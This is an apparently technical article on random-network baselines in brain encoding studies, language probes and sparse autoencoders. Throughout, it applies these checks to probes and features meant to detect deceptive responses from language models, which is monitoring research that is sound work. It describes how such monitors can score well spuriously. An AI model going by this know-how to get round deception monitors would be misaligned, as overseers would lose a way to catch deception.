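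An encoding model is a regression that predicts the brain's response from those activations. Let $x_t$ be the activation vector for piece $t$ of the text, and $y_t$ the response of one voxel to the same piece. The usual version, ridge regression, chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimize

$$\sum_t (y_t - \beta^\top x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights, and each voxel gets its own $\beta$. This regression is close to a linear probe, but it predicts a continuous measurement instead of a yes-or-no label.

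Researchers score the model on text that they left out of the fitting. One common score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Another is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the training average}}$$

An $R^2$ of 0 means the activations were no help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain would score far below 1. Many studies therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach on the data, and divide each model's correlation by it, so a reported score of 100% can correspond to a low raw correlation.

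### Untrained language models scored well above chance

The most influential study of this kind, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), compared 43 language models on three datasets. In the first, volunteers read short passages one sentence at a time during fMRI. In the second, they read single sentences word by word during ECoG, and in the third they listened to stories of about five minutes during fMRI. The noise ceilings were correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20.

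The best model was GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer. It reached close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the single sentences, and 32% on the stories. Its raw correlation was about 0.32 on the passages, or a tenth of the variance, and 0.06 on the stories.

Schrimpf and colleagues also tested the models with random weights, fitting only the regression. The scores were well above chance, and architectures that did well without training tended to do well with it. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, put the average improvement from training in Schrimpf and colleagues' study at around 50%. If that is a relative gain, the untrained models scored about two thirds as high as the trained ones.

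Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that architecture contributes substantially to a model's match with the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues later went further, proposing to view human language processing as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder.

Untrained models don't score this well in every study. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, tested 32 transformer architectures at 100 stages of training. Before training, the average correlation was 0.019 for fMRI and 0.018 for magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The fMRI correlation was significant at $p < 10^{-16}$ but accounts for less than 0.04% of the variance. Scores rose as the models got better at predicting words.

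Pasquiou and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They used fMRI scans of 51 people listening to the whole of *The Little Prince*, and trained their own models, all on the same texts and with the same vocabulary size. The models were GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector; an LSTM, which reads words in sequence; and the transformers GPT-2 and BERT, with up to four layers.

Every untrained model predicted brain activity better than chance. Untrained GloVe, which assigns each word a random vector, and the untrained LSTM did best, with an average correlation of about 0.063 in the most reliable voxels. The four-layer LSTM scored 0.016 higher than GPT-2 and 0.007 higher than BERT. Adding random layers didn't help the LSTM or BERT, and it made GPT-2 worse.

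This ranking fits poorly with the view that transformers are brain-like before training. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that the untrained models mostly capture the brain's similar responses to repeated words. Random GloVe gives a word the same vector every time it appears, so what the regression learns about that word applies directly to new text. An untrained transformer mixes in the surrounding words, which makes the word's vector less consistent. Pasquiou and colleagues inferred this explanation from the ranking and did not test it directly.

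Training raised the average correlation by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for the LSTM, 0.045 for GPT-2 and 0.044 for BERT. Pasquiou and colleagues also took the 10% of voxels that gained most from training for each of the LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT, and found that the three sets overlapped by 75%. The voxels that the untrained models predicted best overlapped across architectures by 79%. But the two groups of voxels overlapped by only 18%. Training therefore seems to add something different from what the untrained models already capture, which a single average score would not show.

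### Shuffled test sets reward closeness in time

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the three datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues' study. They first found that the study had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, which was a problem because the second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set.

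Such shuffled splits are risky because brain activity changes slowly. Two scans a few seconds apart resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as the volunteer's alertness. A regression can therefore predict the second sentence's scan by matching that sentence with the first and third.

To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content. Each sentence gets its own dimension, and a smoothing filter spreads some of that dimension's value to neighboring sentences in the same passage, so the features of sentences from different passages don't overlap. On the passage data with shuffled splits, these features predicted brain activity better than the trained GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7% in the second.

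Contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in either the training or the test set, reduce these features to zero by design. They also changed which layers of GPT2-XL did best, from the early and late layers with shuffled splits to the middle layers. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models in a follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, and found that several of the 2021 study's conclusions depended on shuffled splits. With contiguous splits, one-directional transformers such as GPT-2 no longer did consistently better than other language models. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with higher brain scores. They also identified eight studies that used shuffled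 splits, only one of which clearly reported doing so.

Shuffling may also explain why two untrained versions of GPT-2 scored differently on the passage data in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2024). The version with the standard starting weights scored well above chance, but the one with every weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 scored about zero.

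One difference between the two is in layer normalization, which rescales each vector before a layer processes it. Its scaling weights normally start at 1. If they start at around 0.02 instead, each layer receives a much smaller input and adds little to the residual stream. The activation at the end of a sentence then mainly reflects the last token and its position, with hardly any information from the rest of the passage. Sentences from the same passage would no longer have similar activations, so the regression could not use that similarity to score well on shuffled splits. This explanation is untested, though it fits Hosseini and colleagues' finding that activity still reached the later layers.

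### How an untrained GPT-2 encodes length and position

Contiguous splits remove the benefit of closeness in time, but untrained GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity in the passage data. Feghhi and colleagues suspected that two simple features accounted for this, the number of words in the sentence and its position in the passage, from first to fourth. They proposed how a random network could encode each one.

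Sentence length comes from GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's feed-forward layers. It is defined as $g(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. In an untrained network, the inputs to this function are roughly normal with mean zero. If their standard deviation is $s$, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)] = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+s^2)}}$$

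For $s = 1$ this is 0.28. The layer's second weight matrix turns these positive averages into a vector $m$ that is roughly the same for every token. The activation of token $t$ is then $m + r_t$, where $r_t$ depends on the token and its context. Feghhi and colleagues represented each sentence by the sum of its tokens' activations, which for $n$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} (m + r_t) = n\,m + \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

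The first part grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the second grows more slowly because the random vectors partly cancel. A linear regression can therefore estimate sentence length from how far the sum extends along $m$. If the function's average output were zero, $m$ would be zero too, and length would affect only the spread of the sum, which a linear regression can't detect directly.

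Averaging the activations instead of adding them turns $n\,m$ back into $m$, which is the same for every sentence. A probe that reads one token or the average over a response therefore doesn't get this cue, although it can still detect length in the other ways described earlier.

Sentence position comes from GPT-2's position vectors, which are the same for every text. If the third sentence covers tokens 31 to 45 in one passage and tokens 28 to 43 in another, the sums for the two sentences share 13 position vectors, so the sentences look similar even if they have no words in common.

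Feghhi and colleagues tested the idea by fitting regressions on every combination of three sets of features: length, position and the activations of untrained GPT2-XL. They repeated this for ten random networks and used the best layer of each. The share of the network's explained variance that the simple features account for is

$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + network}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{network}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

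If adding the network to the simple features doesn't improve the prediction, $\Omega$ is 100%. Feghhi and colleagues gave the small and large sets of features separate penalties, because ordinary ridge regression tends to give too little weight to a set with only a few dimensions. They also chose the best combination for each voxel, so that adding useless features couldn't lower the score.

Length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained network explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. Adding the network seemed to help in about 1% of voxels, but in none after correction for the number of voxels tested.

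The best layers also fit the explanation. In the first experiment, where position was especially important, the best layer for six of the ten random networks was the input layer, which already contains the position vectors. In the second, where length was more important, the best layer always came after at least one GELU.

The same method gives a picture of what training adds:

| Features | Share of trained GPT2-XL's explained variance, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
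|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Training gives the model information about words that can't be obtained from length and position. But most of what it adds in these data is also available from fixed word vectors, which ignore context. Beating the untrained baseline is therefore weak evidence for anything as sophisticated as sentence comprehension.

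On the other two datasets, Hadidi and colleagues found the same pattern for untrained GPT2-XL. Position and the number of words per scan accounted for over 98% of the variance it explained on each. The figure is less reliable for the stories, because the network explained so little variance there that $\Omega$ becomes unstable.

The result does not show that the brain responses themselves are trivial. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and neuroscientists have linked this rise to building up the sentence's meaning. Word position alone predicts the rise, and so does an untrained network. Hadidi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signals in the passage and sentence data reflect position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both. They also limit their conclusions to these three datasets, which are small by current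 standards.

### Larger untrained models are stronger baselines

GPT2-XL is small compared with the models that safety researchers probe. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) examined how the untrained baseline changes with model size. They compared the first and last checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and activation vectors of 512 to 5,120 dimensions. Their five datasets included reading times, eye movements and two sets of fMRI scans. They tested four layers on each dataset, for a total of 20 comparisons.

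On four of the datasets, untrained models predicted the human data better as they got larger, at all four layers tested. On the fifth, fMRI scans of people listening to stories, this happened only at the earliest layer. The gain from training shrank significantly with model size in 14 of the 20 comparisons. On three datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of dimensions, since more dimensions give a regression more chances to find a useful predictor. Lin and colleagues compare the untrained transformer to a reservoir computer, a fixed random network that mixes recent inputs in many ways so that a simple trained readout can extract the useful combinations. On this view, larger trained models score higher mostly because of their size.

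The result seems to conflict with Feghhi and colleagues' finding, since untrained models larger than GPT2-XL still added to the prediction for the passage data even though Lin and colleagues had already included sentence length and position as predictors. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues divided this dataset using Schrimpf and colleagues' procedure, so closeness in time may have helped the larger networks. That would not explain the results on the other four datasets, which they divided differently.

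It is also unclear whether training stops helping in large models. Each regression on the passage data had about 200 to 300 training sentences and at least 512 dimensions, so it may have been unable to use the information in a large trained model. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis with ridge regression and got similar results, but they tried only two fixed penalties. They also checked whether the noise ceiling was limiting scores on two datasets. The reading-time scores were far below the ceiling, but the passage scores came closer, and one reached it. They still think the ceiling is unlikely to explain the passage results, because the gain from training had already vanished in smaller models that scored far below it.

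In probing, the untrained network must therefore be the same size as the trained one. A 1-billion-parameter random network can't replace a random version of Llama-3.3-70B, because the larger network may score higher for reasons unrelated to training. Lin and colleagues recommend untrained versions as a standard baseline for measuring what training contributes.

### Visual cortex gives a mixed picture

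Research on vision had produced similar surprises. Its standard models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image and pool the results over neighboring regions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* (2020), Truzzi and Cusack reported that architecture contributed more than learned weights to how well these networks matched the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects.

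In *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition Characterize the Mouse Visual System?*, Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in mice. The network predicted the responses about as well with random weights as with weights trained on object recognition. This could mean that object recognition is the wrong task for modeling mouse vision, in which case the result would be weak evidence about primates.

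Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) found in *Convolutional Architectures Are Cortex-Aligned De Novo* that untrained convolutional networks predict monkey and human visual cortex much better when they have many channels and pool heavily over space. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes the best of them as coming close to classic pretrained models. Widening other architectures helped much less, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Convolutional networks are designed around assumptions about images, for example that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern can appear anywhere.

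A network with random weights is not always a neutral baseline. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, an evolutionary search selected architectures by how well they matched brain data, and the selected networks outscored pretrained classifiers despite having random weights. The selection had already built information about the brain into their architectures.

Other comparisons clearly favor training. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* compared trained and random versions of vision, language and combined models on recordings from electrodes in the brain. The trained models predicted the recordings better at all 278 electrodes in the comparison, with correlations higher by 0.107 on average. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared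 nine architectures on fMRI responses to 62 object images and found that all nine predicted the responses well once trained and fitted.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of analysis. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) revisited his earlier finding that an untrained network matched the primary visual cortex (V1) better than a trained one. He had used representational similarity analysis, which measures how different the brain's responses are for each pair of images, does the same for the network, and correlates the two sets of differences without fitting a regression.

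When he fitted a ridge regression instead, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both of the fMRI datasets he tested, including for all eight volunteers in the second. With the original method, the result depended on the variant used. Of 28 variants on the first dataset, five clearly favored the untrained network, nine clearly favored the trained one, and 14 were inconclusive.

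He traced the untrained network's advantage to a pattern of activity that every image produces in V1. If the analysis leaves this pattern in, the comparison between images mostly reflects how strongly each one excites V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. Differences between images in the untrained network reflected overall response strength more than those in the trained network did, so the untrained network appeared to match V1 better. Removing the common pattern from the first dataset reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the second dataset, leaving the pattern in gave the untrained network a lead of 0.116, and removing the effect of response strength turned that lead into a deficit of 0.009.

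A baseline made only of local brightness and contrast beat every network in the regression tests on both datasets. Much as with sentence length, a simple property of the stimulus predicted brain activity better than the networks did. However, the trained networks in Leutenegger's planned regression analysis were small and had learned from 32-pixel images, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

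### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and three colleagues presented the best-known null result in brain imaging, an fMRI study of a dead Atlantic salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling, as they would have asked a human volunteer. They then tested each voxel for a difference between the photograph and rest periods.

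Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of $p < 0.001$, and some of them formed a small cluster inside the salmon's brain. At that threshold, each voxel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing through noise alone, so we would expect about eight false positives. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 99.9%. Neighboring voxels share noise, which makes larger counts and clusters more likely.

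The solution is to correct for the number of tests. One approach limits the chance of any false positive in the whole brain, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. With either correction, none of the salmon's voxels counted as active. Bennett and colleagues used this example to persuade other researchers to make these corrections, as many were still publishing uncorrected results.

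Probing can have a similar problem when a researcher tests every layer of a model, several token positions and several penalties, then reports the best score. Suppose a test set has 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses, and the probes have learned nothing useful. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 80 unrelated probes, one for each layer of Llama-3.3-70B, would score about 0.60. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so the real inflation would usually be smaller. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this inflation.

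The salmon has become a symbol for null tests in general, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from it. But scanning a dead salmon and probing an untrained network reveal different errors. The photographs had no effect on the salmon's brain, so any apparent response was noise and would not reliably recur in a second scan. Text, however, affects an untrained network's activations. If a probe on a random network scores 0.90 because deceptive prompts contain a certain word, the result will recur with new examples and new random weights, and it will remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. The shuffled-label control is closer to the salmon scan, since it also removes any real connection between the data and what the researcher is trying to detect.

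### Where the analogy with probing stops

In an encoding study, researchers use a network as a source of candidate features to learn what the brain computes. When an untrained network predicts brain activity well, they learn that some of this activity follows features that are easy to extract from the stimulus. This can be a discovery about the brain. A possible example is the finding that the architecture of convolutional networks helps predict activity in visual cortex even without training.

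In probing, the network itself is the object of study. The researcher supplies the label and usually knows it exactly, so there is no scanner noise and often no low ceiling on probe accuracy. It would be a mistake to conclude from a high untrained baseline that transformers have an innate sense of deception, although the reasoning would be the same as for the claim that they are innately brain-like.

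The control is also more direct in probing, because researchers can randomize the language model they are studying. Neuroscientists can randomize the network they use to study the brain, but they have no untrained version of an adult volunteer's brain.

Feghhi and colleagues' method of breaking down a score also works for probes. An untrained baseline gives only a score, and they needed a second step to find that theirs came from sentence length and word position. A probing researcher could test whether a random network's activations predict the labels better than length, position and word counts do. If they don't, those features explain the baseline. The researcher can then often remove the cause, for instance by rewriting the examples so that honest and deceptive responses have the same length. Neuroscientists can also match sentences for length, but they can't stop a volunteer's brain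 from responding to a word's position in a sentence.

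## Random-weight tests of language probes and feature discovery

Language researchers tested untrained networks years before anyone built a deception probe. They found that a random network does nearly as well as a trained one when single words reveal the label, but does worse when the label depends on word order or on what different words have in common. More recently, researchers have used random weights to expose weaknesses in methods that search a model for interpretable features without labels.

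### Random sentence encoders

In 2018, a common way to represent a sentence was to pass its word vectors through an LSTM and pool the outputs into a single vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, trained classifiers on such vectors for ten tasks. One of their encoders had random weights but used pretrained word vectors. A classifier trained on its output identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for the same encoder trained to translate English into French. For the tense of the main verb, the scores were 89.2% and 89.5%. The tense task could be done largely without grammar, because in 95% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. Averaging the word vectors gave 89.1% on the same task.

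One of the random encoder's high scores probably came from some detail of the set-up. Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in some sentences with another that fit its neighbors about equally well, and the classifier had to detect the change. It scored 73.3% with the random encoder and 54.2% with averaged word vectors, so the encoder seemed to capture more than which words were present. Most trained versions of the encoder also scored about 73%. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture must have useful built-in biases. But when Wieting and Kiela (2019) gave the same task to a random LSTM in *No Training Required*, it scored 49.7%, which is chance, and their trained encoders stayed below 55%. They warn that choices about pooling and padding (the filler that brings sentences to equal length) can favor some methods on some tasks.

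Wieting and Kiela's main experiment covered ten practical tasks, such as classifying reviews and questions. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labeled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. All of these encoders started from pretrained word vectors, to which Wieting and Kiela attribute most of the performance. Projecting the 300-dimensional word vectors into 4,096 random dimensions before pooling also helped, raising accuracy on question types from 81.5% to 88.8%. They therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size.

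The gap between random and trained networks also depends on how many examples the probe gets. Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested an LSTM with entirely random weights on two grammatical tagging tasks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. With the full training set, it was only 3 points behind the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on a much finer set of 1,327 tags. With 1% of the data, it did worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, while the best trained model scored only 2 and 9 points lower than it had with the full set.

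Zhang and Bowman think that with enough data, the probe memorizes combinations of neighboring words and their tags. This fits their finding that untrained LSTMs preserve the identity of nearby words better than trained ones. Researchers could check a deception probe for memorization by comparing its scores on trained and untrained networks at several training-set sizes. If the untrained network catches up only when the probe has many examples, the probe is probably memorizing.

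### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied memorization by changing the labels instead of the network. In its control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary has the same randomly chosen tag wherever it occurs. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

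The test used ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and, through memorization, by 21.6 points on the random ones. Shrinking it to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

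Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

The control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so a probe that memorizes the tags will also label those words correctly in new sentences. A probe trained on shuffled labels would instead score at chance on new data, because those labels are random for each example. Hewitt and Liang present the control task as a complement to random networks, since it measures how much a probe can memorize from the trained model's own activations.

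Because a deception label applies to a whole response, a useful control would assign random labels to system prompts rather than to single words. It would train the probe on these labels and test it on new responses to the same prompts. If the probe scored well, a high score on the real labels could also come from recognizing prompts.

### A significance test against random networks

A trained model might beat a single random network by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for this. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

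$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$, and $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model. If three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained model, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

If training made no difference, the trained model would be another draw from the same population as the $B$ random networks, and it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The added 1 counts the trained model itself. The test is valid for any $B$, but its smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

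The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Texts | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | 1,000 sentences from IMDb | All weights random |
| The part of speech of each token | BERT | 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated text | All weights random |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160m | Place names from around the world | Trained embeddings, random layers |

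In the sentiment task, the probe averaged the activations over each sentence. It did clearly better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random networks at any layer, although BERT's advantage grew toward the later layers. The random networks succeeded because words like "awful" and "wonderful" are good clues to a review's verdict, and a random transformer preserves word counts.

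Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Even those layers beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that identifies the word gets most tags right.

The place-name task repeats a 2024 experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who were looking for "world models". A linear regression on Pythia's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. This may be partly because place names contain regional clues, such as "San" or "-burg". Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored higher by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks'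 scores.

The paper concludes that the model learns to encode more about space than its embeddings contain. Beating random layers isn't enough to show this, because random layers lose information. A trained layer that only preserved the embeddings' $R^2$ of 0.45 would also beat the random layers' 0.38. To support the conclusion, the trained layers must also beat the embeddings. The figure of 25 standard deviations doesn't measure how much the model learned, because random networks of the same kind give such similar scores that even a small difference in $R^2$ can be many standard deviations.

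### What the test can and cannot show

The sentiment result shows only that the probes' accuracy is not evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT's activations. The activations may still contain that information. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, where the relevant measure is how much more accurate probes are on the trained model than on the untrained one.

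A non-significant result also doesn't show that training added nothing. The sentiment probes were trained on 900 sentences at a time, and BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can almost certainly fit 900 points in 768 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels, so these probes may have fitted a lot of noise. That noise could hide a real difference, and BERT's growing advantage in later layers suggests there was one. But Zhang and Bowman found that small training sets favor trained networks, which makes the lack of a clear difference more surprising. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 or more sentences would help settle the question.

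Two networks can also reach the same score in different ways. A random network might recognize negative reviews by words like "awful", while BERT might also respond to phrases whose individual words are neutral. Testing both on reviews without obvious sentiment words could reveal this difference. Similarly, in the brain studies, training mostly improved predictions outside the voxels that untrained models predicted best.

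A significant result shows that the trained model is not a typical draw from the chosen population of random networks, but learned structure isn't the only possible reason. For example, if the random weights differ in scale from the trained weights, the test could be detecting that difference instead.

Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately requires more random networks. A standard correction for 12 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The researcher would need at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, the researcher can select the best layer of each network, trained or random, and compare only those scores. This needs fewer random networks because it is a single test, and it accounts for the selection of the best layer by applying the same selection to every network.

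Finally, the test doesn't establish what a probe tracks. *The Dead Salmons* argues that the deeper problem in interpretability is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, for example, a probe fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either the truth or the prescribed answer. If the model learned to represent both during training, the probe could outperform probes on every random network, and we still wouldn't know which one it tracks.

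### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for features without labels. Each one is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The vectors $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. The number $z_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is active, and it is zero for almost all features at any given token. An encoder computes the $z_j$ from $x$, and a decoder stores the directions. Training minimizes reconstruction error while keeping few features active. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. For example, a feature active only during deception would be valuable for monitoring.

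People can't inspect tens of thousands of features, so a language model does it. It reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to judge new examples, for instance by predicting whether a highlighted word activates the feature. The accuracy of these judgments is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. Their main set-up used 64 features per activation dimension, with 32 features active at a time. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder on how well a language model could explain them. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. When they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell almost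 to chance. The method can therefore produce explainable features without a trained network, as long as each token's vector stays consistent.

The randomized and trained models had different features. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with every weight randomized, one feature was active on the token "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". In the trained model, a feature in layer 8 had an explanation about economic development and business, and was most active on phrases such as "Economic Development Authority".

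To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good explanations. In the random models, entropy stayed low, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. The usual score can't distinguish trained models from random ones because "active on the word Stark" is an accurate explanation.

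We would expect a network that preserves token identity to have word-like features. Heap and colleagues make a related argument about sparsity. If the activations are already sparse sums of many directions, they can be written as $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is sparse. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is still a sparse sum with the same $z$ and new directions. In toy experiments, a random network with nonlinear layers also seemed to make its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues don't settle how much of their main result comes from preserving sparse structure and how much from creating it.

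Random networks don't always do this well. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that rare tokens in language already correspond to meaningful concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare or tied to any one token.

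They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders learn more from trained models than from untrained ones, not that the autoencoders learn nothing more. The same caution applies to a feature that a language model has labeled "deception". If the feature is active mainly on words like "lie" and "deceive", the label could be accurate even though the feature doesn't track whether the model is being deceptive.

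### Random directions in a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained language model and randomizes parts of the autoencoder instead. Its baselines therefore test whether the autoencoder, rather than the language model, has learned anything. One baseline fixes the dictionary's directions at random values and trains only the rest of the autoencoder. Another fixes the encoder weights, which determine when each feature becomes active, at random values. A "soft-frozen" version lets the directions change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

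On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the baselines' headline scores were close to those of fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. An editing test might change features of "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then check that its answer for the language spoken there is still French.

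These results look less striking given how much the soft-frozen directions can learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given direction, so training can greatly improve how well a soft-frozen direction matches a real feature.

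With completely fixed directions, the gaps were wider. The autoencoder explained 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and its editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62 instead of 0.72 to 0.74. The gap was much smaller for single-feature probing. In one comparison, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues explain that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. A researcher who searches such a dictionary for the feature that best separates honest from deceptive text should also expect some chance matches.

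They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point was built from about 20 of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial features were active independently of one another, which is probably not true of features in a language model.

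### Concepts in single dimensions

Random networks do much worse in the study by Nalagatla and colleagues, which tested whether the sign of a single dimension can pick out a concept. In untrained models, the signs did this about as well as chance. The researchers counted a concept as detectable if at least one dimension scored 0.75 or higher. By that standard, they detected none of the 175 concepts in untrained Qwen or Gemma and 11 in untrained Mistral.

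They also ran a search without labels, which starts from a token and groups others with similar sign patterns. In the untrained models, the search found nothing in Qwen or Gemma and one group in Mistral, which included "widely", "itched", "installed" and "EqualTo". These words have no obvious common meaning, and the feature was active on 3.4% of the vocabulary.

These results differ from Heap and colleagues' because the two tests are designed differently. Sparse autoencoders learn from running text, in which "Stark" occurs many times, so a feature can score well by recognizing one token. Nalagatla and colleagues present each token once, by itself, and a concept such as "animal" covers many different tokens. In a fully random network, the vectors for "dog" and "horse" are unrelated, so recognizing individual tokens doesn't help identify the concept.

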